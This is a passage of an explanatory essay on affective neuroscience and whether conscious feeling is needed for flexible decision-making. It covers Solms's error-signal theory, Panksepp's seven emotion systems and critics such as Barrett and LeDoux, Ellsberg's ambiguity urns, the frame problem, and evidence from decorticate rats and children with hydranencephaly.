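# Are feelings needed for flexible decisions under uncertainty? The evidence from affective neuroscience and machines

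## The claim that deciding needs feeling, and the terms it uses

Affective neuroscience studies how brains produce emotions, moods and bodily feelings such as hunger and pain. One of its open questions is what feelings do for the animals that have them. Much perception and learning happens without awareness, so it is not obvious why fear or thirst should feel like anything. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, Mark Solms (2021), a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, answers that a feeling is an error signal. It registers whether things are getting better or worse for the animal, and the animal can use it to decide what to do when it has no ready response. Solms builds on Jaak Panksepp's work on the emotional circuits of mammalian brains.

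Someone visiting a friend whose father has just died has no rule for what to say, and no table of the odds that a joke, a memory or silence will help this friend. The visitor says something, senses the mood relax or grow tense, and carries on or changes the subject. If Solms is right, the visitor's own unease and relief largely guide these choices. Solms's own example is a person trying to get out of a room full of carbon dioxide who has never been in such a situation before. The feeling of suffocation grows or fades with each step, and the person turns back or keeps going accordingly.

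Both cases require flexible decision-making, which means choosing well when no instinct, habit or known rule supplies the answer, and adjusting when circumstances change.

### Emotion, feeling, affect and valence

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Foundations of Emotion* calls the nature of emotions highly controversial and describes them as "typically felt experiences". A definition that required experience would rule out in advance the possibility that an emotion can have its effects without being felt. It is more useful to define an emotion as a coordinated state of brain, body and behaviour, such as fear, that the animal may or may not consciously feel.

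A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or a bodily need. A state is conscious, in the sense the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the word in 1974, if there is something it is like to be in that state for whoever is in it. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. They allow that some affective functions may not involve consciousness, but they regard feeling as inherently conscious.

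Affect is the general word for states that are good or bad for whoever is in them, including hunger and pain as well as fear and joy. Valence is that goodness or badness, which is always from someone's point of view. A shortage of oxygen in a burning building is bad for the person inside but, as Solms and colleagues remark, not for the universe.

These terms are easy to confuse. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, describes evidence that people can have a fear response to a sight or sound they are unaware of. This is evidence of unconscious perception of a threat, but not of unconscious fear, since a person can feel afraid without knowing why.

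### Risk and radical uncertainty

The visitor in the first example has no odds to work with. Economists have argued for a century over whether that is a separate condition from having them. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* recounts a distinction Frank Knight drew in 1921. He called measurable uncertainty, such as that in roulette, risk, and considered the unmeasurable kind the only true uncertainty. Sceptics replied that people without odds still behave as if they had some. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine, they think rain more likely, and a sufficiently orderly set of such bets reveals numerical probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage turned this reply into a set of axioms under which all uncertainty reduces to risk.

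Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a case where the reduction fails. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown mixture. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 for drawing it. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, in either urn. But most would rather draw from Urn II, whether the winning colour is red or black.

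No probabilities fit those answers. Preferring Urn II for both red and black implies that each color is more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, which is impossible because the chances of red and black must add up to 1 in each urn. A small minority preferred Urn I both times, which is inconsistent for the same reason. Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with a similar result.

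Does this leave a gap that only a feeling could fill? Not by itself. Ellsberg proposed a rule that reproduces the majority's choice with ordinary arithmetic. The player makes a best guess at the mixture, decides how much confidence to place in it, and gives the remaining weight to the worst case:

$$\text{value} = \rho \times \text{estimated payoff} + (1 - \rho) \times \text{worst expected payoff}$$

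Here $\rho$ is the confidence, between 0 and 1. With a guess of half red and half black and a confidence of 0.6, a bet on either colour from Urn I is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 dollars. The same bet on Urn II is worth 50 dollars. People may well feel uneasy about Urn I, but applying the rule doesn't require that feeling.

The player drawing from the urn also knows every possible outcome, since there are only two colours and one prize. *Radical Uncertainty* (Kay and King, 2020) is about situations where people lack even this knowledge: "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." In the broad sense, radical uncertainty covers both unknown probabilities and unknown possibilities. Laboratory tasks tend to resemble the urn, because an experimenter usually has to fix the possible outcomes in order to score the choices. Good performance on such a task, by a person or a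 machine, is therefore weaker evidence about decisions like the visit to the grieving friend, where the possible outcomes are not all known in advance.

### Homeostasis, prediction error and reward learning

Solms's idea of an error signal comes from homeostasis, the process that keeps a quantity such as body temperature within the range needed for survival. The value or range to which the system returns is its settling point. For human core body temperature, Solms and colleagues give 36.5 to 37.5 °C. When the temperature drifts out of that range, the body acts to correct it, and many of its responses are automatic. An overheated mammal, for example, sweats or pants. Automatic responses fail when the surroundings differ too much from those in which they evolved. Breathing usually corrects the balance of gases in the blood, but in a burning building it draws in more of the wrong gas.

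A household thermostat also detects a deviation and corrects it, presumably without feeling anything. Solms adds that some animals feel the changes in the deviation, so that moving away from the settling point is unpleasant and moving back is pleasant. Someone who comes in from the snow and stands by a fire can therefore feel good while still much too cold.

A prediction error is a different comparison. It is the gap between what was expected and what happened, and it is the basis of most models of reward learning, in which an animal or a program comes to repeat whatever has paid off. The simplest version is

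$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

where $V$ is the reward expected from an action, $r$ the reward that arrives, and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the expected reward is 4, the actual reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the expectation rises to 4.6. Next time the surprise is a little smaller.

The equation does not require $r$ to feel good. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the underlying principle, his Law of Effect, in terms of behaviour and its consequences. Reward makes an action more frequent, and punishment makes it rarer. Solms replaces this with a "Law of Affect", in which pleasure makes an action more frequent and unpleasure makes it rarer. The change is substantial because a learning curve can show that reward changed behaviour, but not whether the reward had to be felt.

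### Three claims of rising strength

"Deciding needs feeling" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the mildest of them often gets counted in favour of the others.

1. The signal claim: brains use emotional signals to decide.
2. The feeling claim: the animal must consciously feel those signals for them to do this work.
3. The necessity claim: no system without feelings can be as flexible.

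If a drug stopped the brain from registering carbon dioxide, and people who had taken it blundered around the gas-filled room while everyone else found the door, that would be good evidence for the signal claim. It would neither support nor weaken the feeling claim, because the drug would have removed both the detection of the gas and the feeling of suffocation, and either loss could explain the blundering. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether people who still registered the gas but felt no distress got out.

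The necessity claim is about every possible system, so no experiment on people alone could establish it. A small robot with a gas meter might well escape the burning room by continuing while the reading falls and turning when it rises. This would not refute the necessity claim, because the robot has only one need and its builder supplied the rule in advance, which is hardly flexibility. But it would show that the burning room alone is too easy a case to prove that feelings are necessary.

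Solms holds the signal claim and the feeling claim but is more cautious about the necessity claim. He concedes that a non-conscious mechanism could conceivably have done the same job, and compares consciousness to legs, which humans happen to have although there are other ways of getting about. In a later paper, Solms and colleagues come closer to the necessity claim. They doubt that the function of feeling could be performed without any experience, so they think a machine that performed it in the right way would feel something. If a machine counted as feeling simply because it was flexible, the necessity claim would be true by definition and no machine could be evidence against it. Solms and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their case on the agent's mechanism rather than its behaviour, but they still have to show that this mechanism is enough for feeling.

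### From Simon's interrupt to Solms

Versions of the signal claim are much older than Solms's theory, and one of the clearest came from computer modelling. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that programs meant to simulate human thought had no emotions and seemed to pursue one goal at a time. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, treated this as a design problem. A mind that can attend to only a few things at once has to take its goals in turn. A queue is good enough for needs like hunger, which can usually wait until a letter is finished, but not for an urgent threat like a flying stone. The system therefore needs some process that monitors for urgent needs during the current task and can interrupt it.

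Simon identified this interrupt with emotion. A sudden loud event, a bodily need that is becoming critical or an anxious association in memory can trigger it. He also expected it to fade with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with more skill can talk while riding, with fewer interruptions and less emotion. For Simon, emotion arises mostly in unexpected and unfamiliar situations, which is close to Solms's later view of feeling.

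The two differ on experience. Simon assumed that feelings arise from the bodily arousal that an interrupt may set off, and said he would largely ignore them. His theory includes the signal claim but not the feeling claim. Simple interrupts of the kind he described already existed in computer models of learning.

An interrupt helps a mind decide when to switch tasks. In a 1987 book on the rationality of emotion, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa asked how a mind settles what to think about at all. He started from the frame problem, which began as a technical nuisance in artificial intelligence. A program that describes the world in logical sentences needs one sentence to say that painting a box changes its colour, another to say that painting the box does not move it, and another to say that moving the box does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, the programmer has to write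 almost M × N statements about what stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this narrow version as more or less solved. There is much less agreement about the wider version, which concerns relevance.

Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrates the wider problem with three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first knows that the battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come along. The second works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room adding irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

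A fixed list of what is relevant would not solve the robot's problem, because relevance depends on the task. When someone takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is that the cup can now be filled if they are making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare if they are cleaning the cupboard. Recognising which situation one is in already requires picking out its relevant features, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw as a regress.

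De Sousa answered that emotion picks out what to consider. "No logic determines salience," he wrote, in a passage that Majeed quotes. Emotion makes some things stand out and keeps most others from coming to mind. He compared this with perception, which can be unaffected by what a person knows. For example, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them and found them equal. Similarly, most of what a frightened person knows has no effect on him or her for a while. Another philosopher, Seager, sums up the proposal as nature's solution to the frame problem.

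Majeed accepts that emotions direct attention but thinks the comparison with perception is misleading. A robot facing a bomb needs to remember where the exits are and that bombs are hard to defuse, so the usefulness of emotion does not come from shutting out knowledge, even if doing so sometimes saves time and effort. Moreover, fear can direct attention to the exits only after the brain has classed the ticking as dangerous, which is already a judgement of relevance. Evolution and past experience can supply such judgements for familiar threats, but these judgements are least reliable in new situations, where emotion is supposed to be most needed. *The frame problem between cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (2026) continues the discussion by examining how far emotional salience can go towards solving the frame problem.

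Even if de Sousa was right about people, the frame problem is only weak support for the necessity claim. The problem is hardest for a reasoner that stores its knowledge as sentences and has to work out which of them matter. A machine designed differently might be able to narrow its attention quickly without feeling anything.

In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily reactions learned from past outcomes mark some options as good and others as bad before deliberate reasoning has got far. Panksepp argued in *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) that the basic emotions come from evolutionarily old circuits beneath the cortex, which humans share with other mammals, and that other mammals feel these emotions too. Solms connected Panksepp's account to homeostasis, proposing that each feeling is how an animal registers whether a need is growing or shrinking.

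## Panksepp's seven basic emotion systems and the brainstem

As a doctoral student, Panksepp put electrodes into the brains of rats and found that a small current made them attack another rat furiously at some sites and bite a mouse quietly at others. Davis and Montag (2019) report in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* that when the rats could control the current, they worked to turn it off at the sites for furious attack and on at the sites for quiet attack. Panksepp concluded that the first state felt bad to the rat and the second felt good. The quiet attack later turned out to come from the system that animals use to search for food.

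In much of Panksepp's later evidence, stimulating a spot deep in the brain produces a recognisable emotional behaviour, and the animal then tries to prolong the current or stop it. This is good evidence for the signal claim, since the stimulated state changes what the animal chooses to do. Panksepp thought it was also good evidence that the animal feels something, and most of his disputes with other researchers were about that inference.

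### The seven systems

By 1998 Panksepp had identified seven emotional systems. He wrote their names in capitals because each refers to a particular brain network (Panksepp, 2011, *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*). Everyday words like "anger", by contrast, cover a mixture of instinct, learning and thought.

The systems lie mostly below the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Several run through the periaqueductal grey, a sleeve of cells around a fluid channel in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem. Above the midbrain are the hypothalamus, which monitors bodily needs, and the thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex.

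| System | Typical triggers | Behaviour | Main circuits and chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Bodily needs, novelty | Sniffing, exploring, foraging, hunting | Dopamine pathway from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens; lateral hypothalamus |
| RAGE | Restraint, frustration, rivals | Hissing, biting, furious attack | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey; substance P |
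| FEAR | Pain, sudden noises, the smell of a predator | Freezing, fleeing | Amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey; benzodiazepines reduce it |
| LUST | Sex hormones, potential mates | Courtship, mating | Hypothalamus; sex hormones, oxytocin, vasopressin |
| CARE | Giving birth, contact with infants | Nursing and protecting young | Hypothalamus, ventral tegmental area; oxytocin, prolactin |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Separation from a parent or companions | Crying, searching for contact | Periaqueductal grey, thalamus, anterior cingulate cortex; opioids reduce it |
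| PLAY | Safe company, especially of other young animals | Wrestling, chasing, chirping | Parts of the thalamus; stimulant drugs reduce it |

Some of the names are easy to misread. RAGE covers the furious attack in Panksepp's first experiment, while hunting belongs to SEEKING. PANIC/GRIEF is the distress of a young animal that has lost its mother. It has little to do with running away from a predator.

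Researchers still disagree about which systems belong on the list. Panksepp left out hunger because he counted it as a bodily need, and social dominance because he thought animals acquire it through experience. *Affective Neuronal Selection* adds a DISGUST system and a POWER system.

SEEKING matters most for decisions under uncertainty because it gets an animal moving before the animal knows what it will find. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) describes it as an urge to pursue goals whose outcome is unknown, without which no mammal would leave the nest. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) explains how a bodily need triggers this urge. When the body cannot automatically make up for a shortage of water, the animal feels thirsty and starts to forage, driven by dopamine. Solms regards foraging as an inherited prediction that what the animal needs is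 somewhere in the world, though the prediction does not specify where.

Animals learn where to find what they need. A rat that has found water behind a certain rock will go straight to that rock the next time it is thirsty. In Solms's reading, SEEKING has no particular object at first and becomes "wanting", the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's term for dopamine-driven motivation, once the animal has learned which things satisfy which needs.

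SEEKING therefore provides the new experience that flexible decision-making needs, but it does not choose between options. A thirsty animal that kept exploring every direction with the same energy, whatever it found, would not be flexible. It also needs to register when one direction is turning out better than another.

### Instinct, learning and thought

Panksepp divided emotional life into three levels. The primary level is instinct, such as the fear a rat shows at the smell of a cat even if it has never met one. The secondary level is learning, as when the same rat comes to fear the sight of a cat only after one has threatened it. The tertiary level is thought, which in people includes worrying about a threat that is days away or deciding that an earlier fear was silly.

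In Panksepp's view, the instinctive level is already conscious. He called this kind of consciousness anoetic, meaning experience without the knowledge that one is having it. He thought the mechanisms of learning, which attach raw feelings to times, places and objects, are largely unconscious. Thought adds the ability to notice and reflect on a feeling, and it can prolong the feeling through rumination or dampen it.

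The seven systems alone cannot explain flexible decisions, which begin when instinctive responses are no longer enough. Solms says that freezing and fleeing are innate, but that each animal has to learn what to fear and what else it might do about it. Davis and Montag give the example of people under threat, who learned over the centuries to reach for a sword, and later a pistol, instead of clenching their fists. If the basic systems help with a new problem, they do so mainly by marking how things are going as good or bad, which learning and thought can then use.

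### Stimulation, drugs and lesions

Researchers have two main ways to test whether an animal seeks or avoids the state that stimulation produces. They can give it a lever that starts or stops the current, or they can stimulate it in one of two compartments and later let it move freely between them with the current off. An animal that then spends most of its time in the compartment where it was stimulated has learned a preference for that place, while one that keeps away has learned an aversion.

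Rats' calls provide a separate check. Rats make long calls at about 22 kHz in unpleasant situations and short chirps at about 50 kHz during play and tickling. According to Panksepp, at every site where electrical stimulation produced chirps, rats would also press a lever to stimulate themselves. Chirping and pressing a lever are very different actions, so this agreement makes it less likely that the current simply forced a particular movement.

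Drugs can affect some of the systems more than others. Panksepp noticed that opioid withdrawal resembles the distress of people whose relationships have broken down, and he guessed that the brain's own opioids soothe the pain of separation. His group found that low doses of morphine calmed the crying of separated puppies. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, he adds that benzodiazepines strongly reduce fear but do little for separation distress, while very low doses of opioids reduce separation distress more than fear. Early psychiatric drugs had a similar pattern of effects in people. Diazepam helped with general anxiety but not with panic attacks, and imipramine did the reverse.

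Lesions show which parts of a circuit depend on which. Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger triggered rage in cats by stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal grey. After they destroyed the periaqueductal grey, stimulating the amygdala or the hypothalamus no longer produced rage. But the periaqueductal grey could still produce rage without the other two areas. Cats with small lesions in the periaqueductal grey no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

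People's reports are the only evidence that describes feelings directly. Panksepp lists patients in whom stimulation below the cortex brought on sudden sadness, panic, or laughter with amusement. Stimulating the periaqueductal grey produces intense feelings that fade soon after the current stops. Stimulating the cortex generally has much less effect. Panksepp had most of his own neocortex stimulated with magnetic pulses and noticed only very mild changes in mood.

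### Barrett's objection to dedicated circuits

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks this evidence is much messier than Panksepp made it sound. In her theory, the brain constructs fear, anger and other emotions from more general good and bad feelings, using learned concepts, and has no circuit dedicated to fear. Her 2006 argument relied largely on brain scans and bodily measurements, which had not shown a consistent pattern for each emotion.

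Panksepp replied that scans are the wrong tool. The circuits below the cortex are small, slow and tangled, so they are hard to tell apart on a scan. People also have to lie still in a scanner, which rules out sobbing, wild play and lashing out in anger. Scans show which areas are active during an emotion, whereas stimulation and lesions can show which areas cause it. Panksepp complained that only about 2 per cent of the research references Barrett cited were on animal emotions.

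In *Jaak Panksepp*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett replies that the stimulation studies do not support Panksepp either. She quotes Elliot Valenstein, an authority on brain stimulation, who wrote in 1973 that in a large percentage of cases animals show no specific behaviour, however carefully the researcher places the electrode. Even in rats, he wrote, stimulation "produces very variable results". Barrett also accuses Panksepp of a "mental inference fallacy", which means reading a mental state into a behaviour, as when an observer sees a dog growl and concludes that it is angry.

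Valenstein's point weakens the simple view that each of seven systems produces one emotion, but it weakens the evidence from drug experiments less. Those experiments are fairly good evidence that fear and separation distress rely on partly different mechanisms, because if both were the same general bad state, a drug that greatly reduced one should reduce the other about as much. The evidence for exactly seven systems, each with its own feeling, is weaker, and Panksepp's own side more or less concedes this. Davis and Montag say that much more research is needed to be sure how many distinct primary affects there are. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, say it is unclear whether particular sites in the periaqueductal grey produce particular emotions.

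Panksepp thought the number of distinct feelings matters for decision-making. He asked how feelings could prepare an animal for different needs if they were only good or bad. An animal whose thirst felt just like its hunger would not know whether to look for water or food. The example shows that an animal needs more than one kind of signal, but the signals might differ without being felt, as those from a machine's water and fuel gauges do.

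### What approach and avoidance can show

Panksepp took lever pressing as evidence that rats have feelings. He reasoned that because the current brings no food, water or company, whatever makes the rat come back for more must be a state of its own brain. He also pointed out that people who receive current at corresponding sites report feelings that match the animals' behaviour, and that people normally feel rewards and punishments. Unless someone could show that rewards and punishments usually work unconsciously in people, he thought the sensible conclusion was that other mammals feel them too.

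The main rival explanation is reinforcement without feeling, in which the current only makes the preceding action more likely. Panksepp dismissed this idea, saying that reinforcement is a procedure for training animals and that nobody had demonstrated a process of reinforcement in the brain. He compared it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought materials released when they burned.

This seems too harsh. The learning rule in the previous section works whether or not the reward is felt, so reinforcement without feeling is possible, although mammals' brains may not work that way. Experiments on unconscious emotion in people bear on this question more directly than lever-pressing experiments do.

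Behaviour can outlast feeling. Panksepp noted that rats continue to make the sniffing movements typical of SEEKING under full anaesthesia. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021) recounts a nineteenth-century observation by Eduard Pflüger. A decapitated frog moved restlessly, and if someone pulled its paw, it hid the paw under its belly and crouched. Pflüger took these movements as signs of discomfort and fear. Friedrich Goltz, who removed frogs' forebrains, concluded that a response to a stimulus is not evidence either way about whether the animal feels it.

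Pressing a lever is better evidence of feeling than withdrawing a paw, because the animal has to learn an arbitrary action and repeat it for its result. How much better depends on how much of such learning can happen without feeling, which is disputed.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that the circuits exist but denies that their activity is a feeling. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012) he called them survival circuits. They detect a threat, for example, and organise the body's defence against it. He distinguishes this from conscious fear, which he says depends on the cortex. Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits*, quote his explanation of why people report fear when a surgeon stimulates the amygdala. LeDoux said the amygdala does not feel the fear itself but activates other networks, which supply working memory with inputs that the person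 then labels as fear.

Panksepp replied that if feelings arose in the cortex, stimulating the cortex should be the easiest way to produce reward and punishment. Instead, the lowest brain regions need the least current. He also cited brain scans by Damasio's group, taken while people relived strong emotions, which showed increased activity below the cortex and reduced blood flow in many areas of the cortex.

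Neither reply rules out LeDoux's view. A light knock on the elbow can send a strong tingle into the fingers because many nerve fibres run close together there, but nobody thinks the elbow feels it. The brainstem could also be an efficient place to trigger fear because its nerve fibres are packed closely together, even if the feeling arises elsewhere. Lower blood flow in many areas of the cortex is compatible with a few other areas producing the feeling.

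Panksepp's strongest reply was that animals still seek out brain stimulation after losing their entire cortex. In *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, he uses this finding against the idea that feelings depend on working memory. The finding shows that feeling does not need a cortex only if seeking out the stimulation is a sign of feeling, and those who think feeling needs a cortex can deny that it is. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to believe that an animal or person without a cortex feels something. For Panksepp and Solms, the best reason is how such animals and people behave in the rest of their lives.

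### Rats and children without a cortex

Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth grow up surprisingly normal. In Ian Whishaw's review, which Davis and Montag summarise, these rats suckled, reached a nearly normal weight and groomed themselves. Six out of eight females raised their litters successfully, and the young rats played as much as normal rats of their age. When Panksepp's group repeated the play experiments, the rats without a cortex were as keen to play as the rest, but they pinned each other less often and more briefly. The group attributed the difference in pinning to clumsiness and a weaker sense of touch.

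Panksepp also asked 16 graduate students to watch two young rats for half an hour and pick the one without a cortex. Most wrongly picked the normal rat. Much smaller lesions in one part of the thalamus reduced pinning by 73 per cent and made rats less inclined to start a game. So play depends more on certain small areas deep in the brain than on the whole cortex.

These rats can also learn. One froze when the experimenters returned it to a cage where the resident rat had attacked it. Huston and Borbély (1973) also found that rats missing most of the forebrain could learn to perform an action when rewarded with electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus.

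The learning has limits. In a 1984 experiment by Whishaw and Bryan Kolb, rats without a cortex learned to swim to a visible platform but could not learn the position of one hidden under the surface, which a rat has to work out from landmarks around the pool. Roughly, these rats could still learn that a thing or a place was good or bad, but had trouble when getting there meant combining several pieces of information. Goltz's frogs, which had lost the whole forebrain, were much more impaired. They sat still for long periods and ignored prey even when starving. The comparison is loose because the species differ, but it suggests that exploring needs brain structures beyond the brainstem, though not a cortex.

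The human evidence comes from hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. Alan Shewmon and colleagues (1999) examined four children with the condition and judged them all conscious. Björn Merker, whose 2007 account Solms quotes at length, read more than 26,000 emails between parents and carers of such children. He also spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video.

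Merker saw children who smiled, giggled and laughed when a familiar adult played with them, and who fussed, arched their backs and cried at things they disliked. They preferred certain toys, tunes and people. Some had learned to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise, or to work a switch that turned on a favourite toy, and they seemed pleased when it worked. Some also had absence seizures, in which a child briefly stops responding. Parents could tell when these seizures began and ended, which suggests that the children were conscious between them.

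Working a switch for a toy is more than a reflex, but it does not show that a child can change their behavior when circumstances change. A simple test would be to disconnect the switch, connect another one, and see how long the child took to start using it. Merker did not run such tests. The children's severe motor disabilities would make the results hard to interpret anyway, since a child might know what to do but be unable to do it.

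Key and colleagues object to almost every step in the argument from these observations to feeling without a cortex. Merker noted that children with hydranencephaly often have remnants of cortex, but he did not analyse scans of the children he met or test their senses and behaviour quantitatively. Many responses can also occur without awareness. Some occur even in children who lack both the midbrain and the cortex, and in adults under ether.

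Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis* that hydranencephaly probably results from a blockage of both carotid arteries, which supply the front and sides of the brain. A different pair of arteries supplies the back, so some visual cortex usually survives. A scan of one 16-year-old patient showed that the remaining tissue in the occipital and frontal lobes was taking up glucose, which suggests that it was working. Solms's description of children with hydranencephaly as born without a cortex is therefore too strong in most cases.

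Young brains also reorganise themselves more readily than adult ones. When surgeons redirect visual signals to the auditory cortex of a newborn ferret, that area learns to process vision. Solms cites this as support for his view that the cortex is a general-purpose store with no special capacity for consciousness. But if cortex is so adaptable, a small surviving piece might take over much of what the missing parts would have done. That would weaken any inference Solms draws from children who have some cortex left.

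Part of the problem does not apply to an adult patient known as B, whose brain had already matured when encephalitis damaged it. He lost the insula and amygdala on both sides and much of the anterior cingulate cortex, areas that researchers have proposed as essential to emotional feeling. According to his wife, the research team and strangers who observed him, he kept a full range of appropriate emotions. His case counts against theories that place feeling in the insula in particular, but it does not settle whether feeling is possible without cortex, because he still had plenty of other cortex.

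The rats are better evidence on that point because a surgeon deliberately removed their cortex. However, rats cannot report their feelings, and the people able to do so still have much of their cortex.

### Does the brainstem produce feelings or only enable them?

Solms notes that the smallest lesions known to cause coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei, small groups of cells in the upper brainstem. He applies a standard test from neuropsychology: if a structure performs a function, destroying the structure should abolish the function. In his view, the brainstem passes this test for consciousness and the cortex fails it.

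The usual answer is that the brainstem switches on the cortex, which then produces the experience. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" that do not supply the content of experience. Similarly, unplugging a television makes the picture disappear, but the picture does not come from the plug. Ing and colleagues point out that both sides agree that consciousness needs the brainstem. They disagree about whether the brainstem is enough.

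Solms replies that a mere power supply would have no particular quality, whereas the brainstem seems to produce moods and emotions. Stimulating it causes specific feelings, and most psychiatric drugs act on chemicals such as serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, which come from cells in the brainstem. The evidence from stimulation has some force, but the evidence from drugs is less convincing. These chemicals spread throughout the cortex, so drugs that alter them could change mood by changing what the cortex does.

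Sal-Sarria and colleagues add a distinction that helps Solms's case. They attribute wakefulness to the reticular activating system, a network of brainstem cells that arouses the rest of the brain, and the good or bad quality of experience to the periaqueductal grey. Large lesions of the periaqueductal grey abolish nearly all outward signs of consciousness in several species, while lesions confined to it can leave an animal awake but without any emotional expression. This suggests that the periaqueductal grey does more than switch consciousness on and off. But it also helps to control calls, freezing and flight, so an animal with such a lesion might still feel an emotion but have lost some of the means to show it.

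There is also evidence that a working brainstem is not enough for consciousness. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) notes that disorders of consciousness can occur with the brainstem intact, often with reduced activity in the frontal and parietal cortex. *Different diseases, same circuits* (2025) attributes the content of experience to the cortex and deeper structures working together. Solms could reply that patients who do not respond may still have raw feelings, and *Illuminating consciousness* describes patients in a vegetative state who could answer by thought alone. But this reply implies that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness, and Solms relies on behaviour when he argues that children with hydranencephaly are conscious.

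*Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and colleagues, 2025) examines how an emotional response develops across the whole brain. The researchers blew puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both species blinked immediately and then kept their eyes partly closed for a while. People called the puffs unpleasant, and one said "it made me jump!" Mice kept their eyes closed for longer as the puffs continued, recovered slowly after the last one, and became less interested in rewards. The researchers treated the blink as a reflex and the lingering closure as part of an emotional response.

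They then gave both species ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses makes people feel detached. Both species still blinked at the puffs, but their eyes stayed closed less afterward. People still noticed the puffs but mostly stopped finding them unpleasant. The brain recordings came from thousands of cells in mice and from electrodes that patients already had implanted for clinical reasons, with seven patients in the main analysis. In both species, a puff triggered activity across the brain almost immediately, followed by a slower pattern. Ketamine shortened the slower activity without changing the fast response. In mice, activity in the midbrain tended to be brief, while activity in the frontal cortex and certain parts of the thalamus lasted longer.

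In one of the experiments, which bears directly on the dispute about the brainstem, the researchers inhibited the part of the mouse thalamus that passes touch signals from the eye to the cortex. This weakened the lingering closure, the emotional part of the response, relative to the blink. The blink runs through the brainstem, so the signal had evidently arrived there. The result therefore counts against the idea that the brainstem produces the whole response alone. Panksepp might have answered that a puff of air causes an unpleasant sensation, which he kept separate from emotions like FEAR and RAGE. He and Solms accepted that the cortex processes some unpleasant sensations. The experiment is also another case of inferring feelings from behaviour, since it measured the eyelids of mice.

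The ketamine result in people comes closer than most to separating a signal from the feeling that goes with it, because the participants still registered the puffs but found them less unpleasant. However, ketamine also shortened the brain's lasting response to the puffs, so it changed the signal and the feeling together. The participants also had no decision to make. An experiment in which they had to learn by trial and error how to avoid the puffs, with and without ketamine, would better test whether the unpleasantness helps people to choose.

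## Feeling as an error signal in Solms's theory

Solms uses blood pressure as an example of homeostasis without consciousness. The body regulates it without any feeling, and can regulate it badly for years before anyone notices. In his theory, feelings begin when automatic regulation is no longer enough and the animal has to act on the outside world without already knowing what to do.

People usually feel nothing when they have high blood pressure, even though it is a dangerous departure from the normal range that the body has failed to correct. This might look like a counterexample, but in *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018), Solms and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose mathematics Solms uses, stress that most vital needs can only be met by dealing with the outside world. An animal short of air or water can go and look for some, so a feeling might help it. An animal could probably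 do little about its blood pressure, so a feeling would have been useless.

### From an unmet need to a habit

The process starts when a quantity, such as the amount of water in the blood, leaves its normal range. The brain has only indirect evidence of this. Solms and colleagues point out that a human brain of about 1.5 kg has to infer the condition of a body of about 70 kg through roughly 10 million sensory neurons.

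Solms describes reflexes and instincts as predictions that natural selection has supplied. An overheated dog pants because panting cooled its ancestors, and as long as panting works, the dog has no use for a feeling. Solms and colleagues think that where these automatic responses fail, animals without feelings would behave more and more randomly. The few that happened to do the right thing would survive, and over many generations their descendants might acquire a new instinct. An animal that can feel whether its efforts are working can change its behavior within its own lifetime.

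According to Solms and Friston, an animal that can feel has displeasure as it moves away from its settling point and pleasure as it moves back, and both feelings stop when it gets there. Someone who has drunk enough feels neither thirst nor the pleasure of quenching it. So pleasure, like displeasure, is a sign that the animal has not yet reached its settling point.

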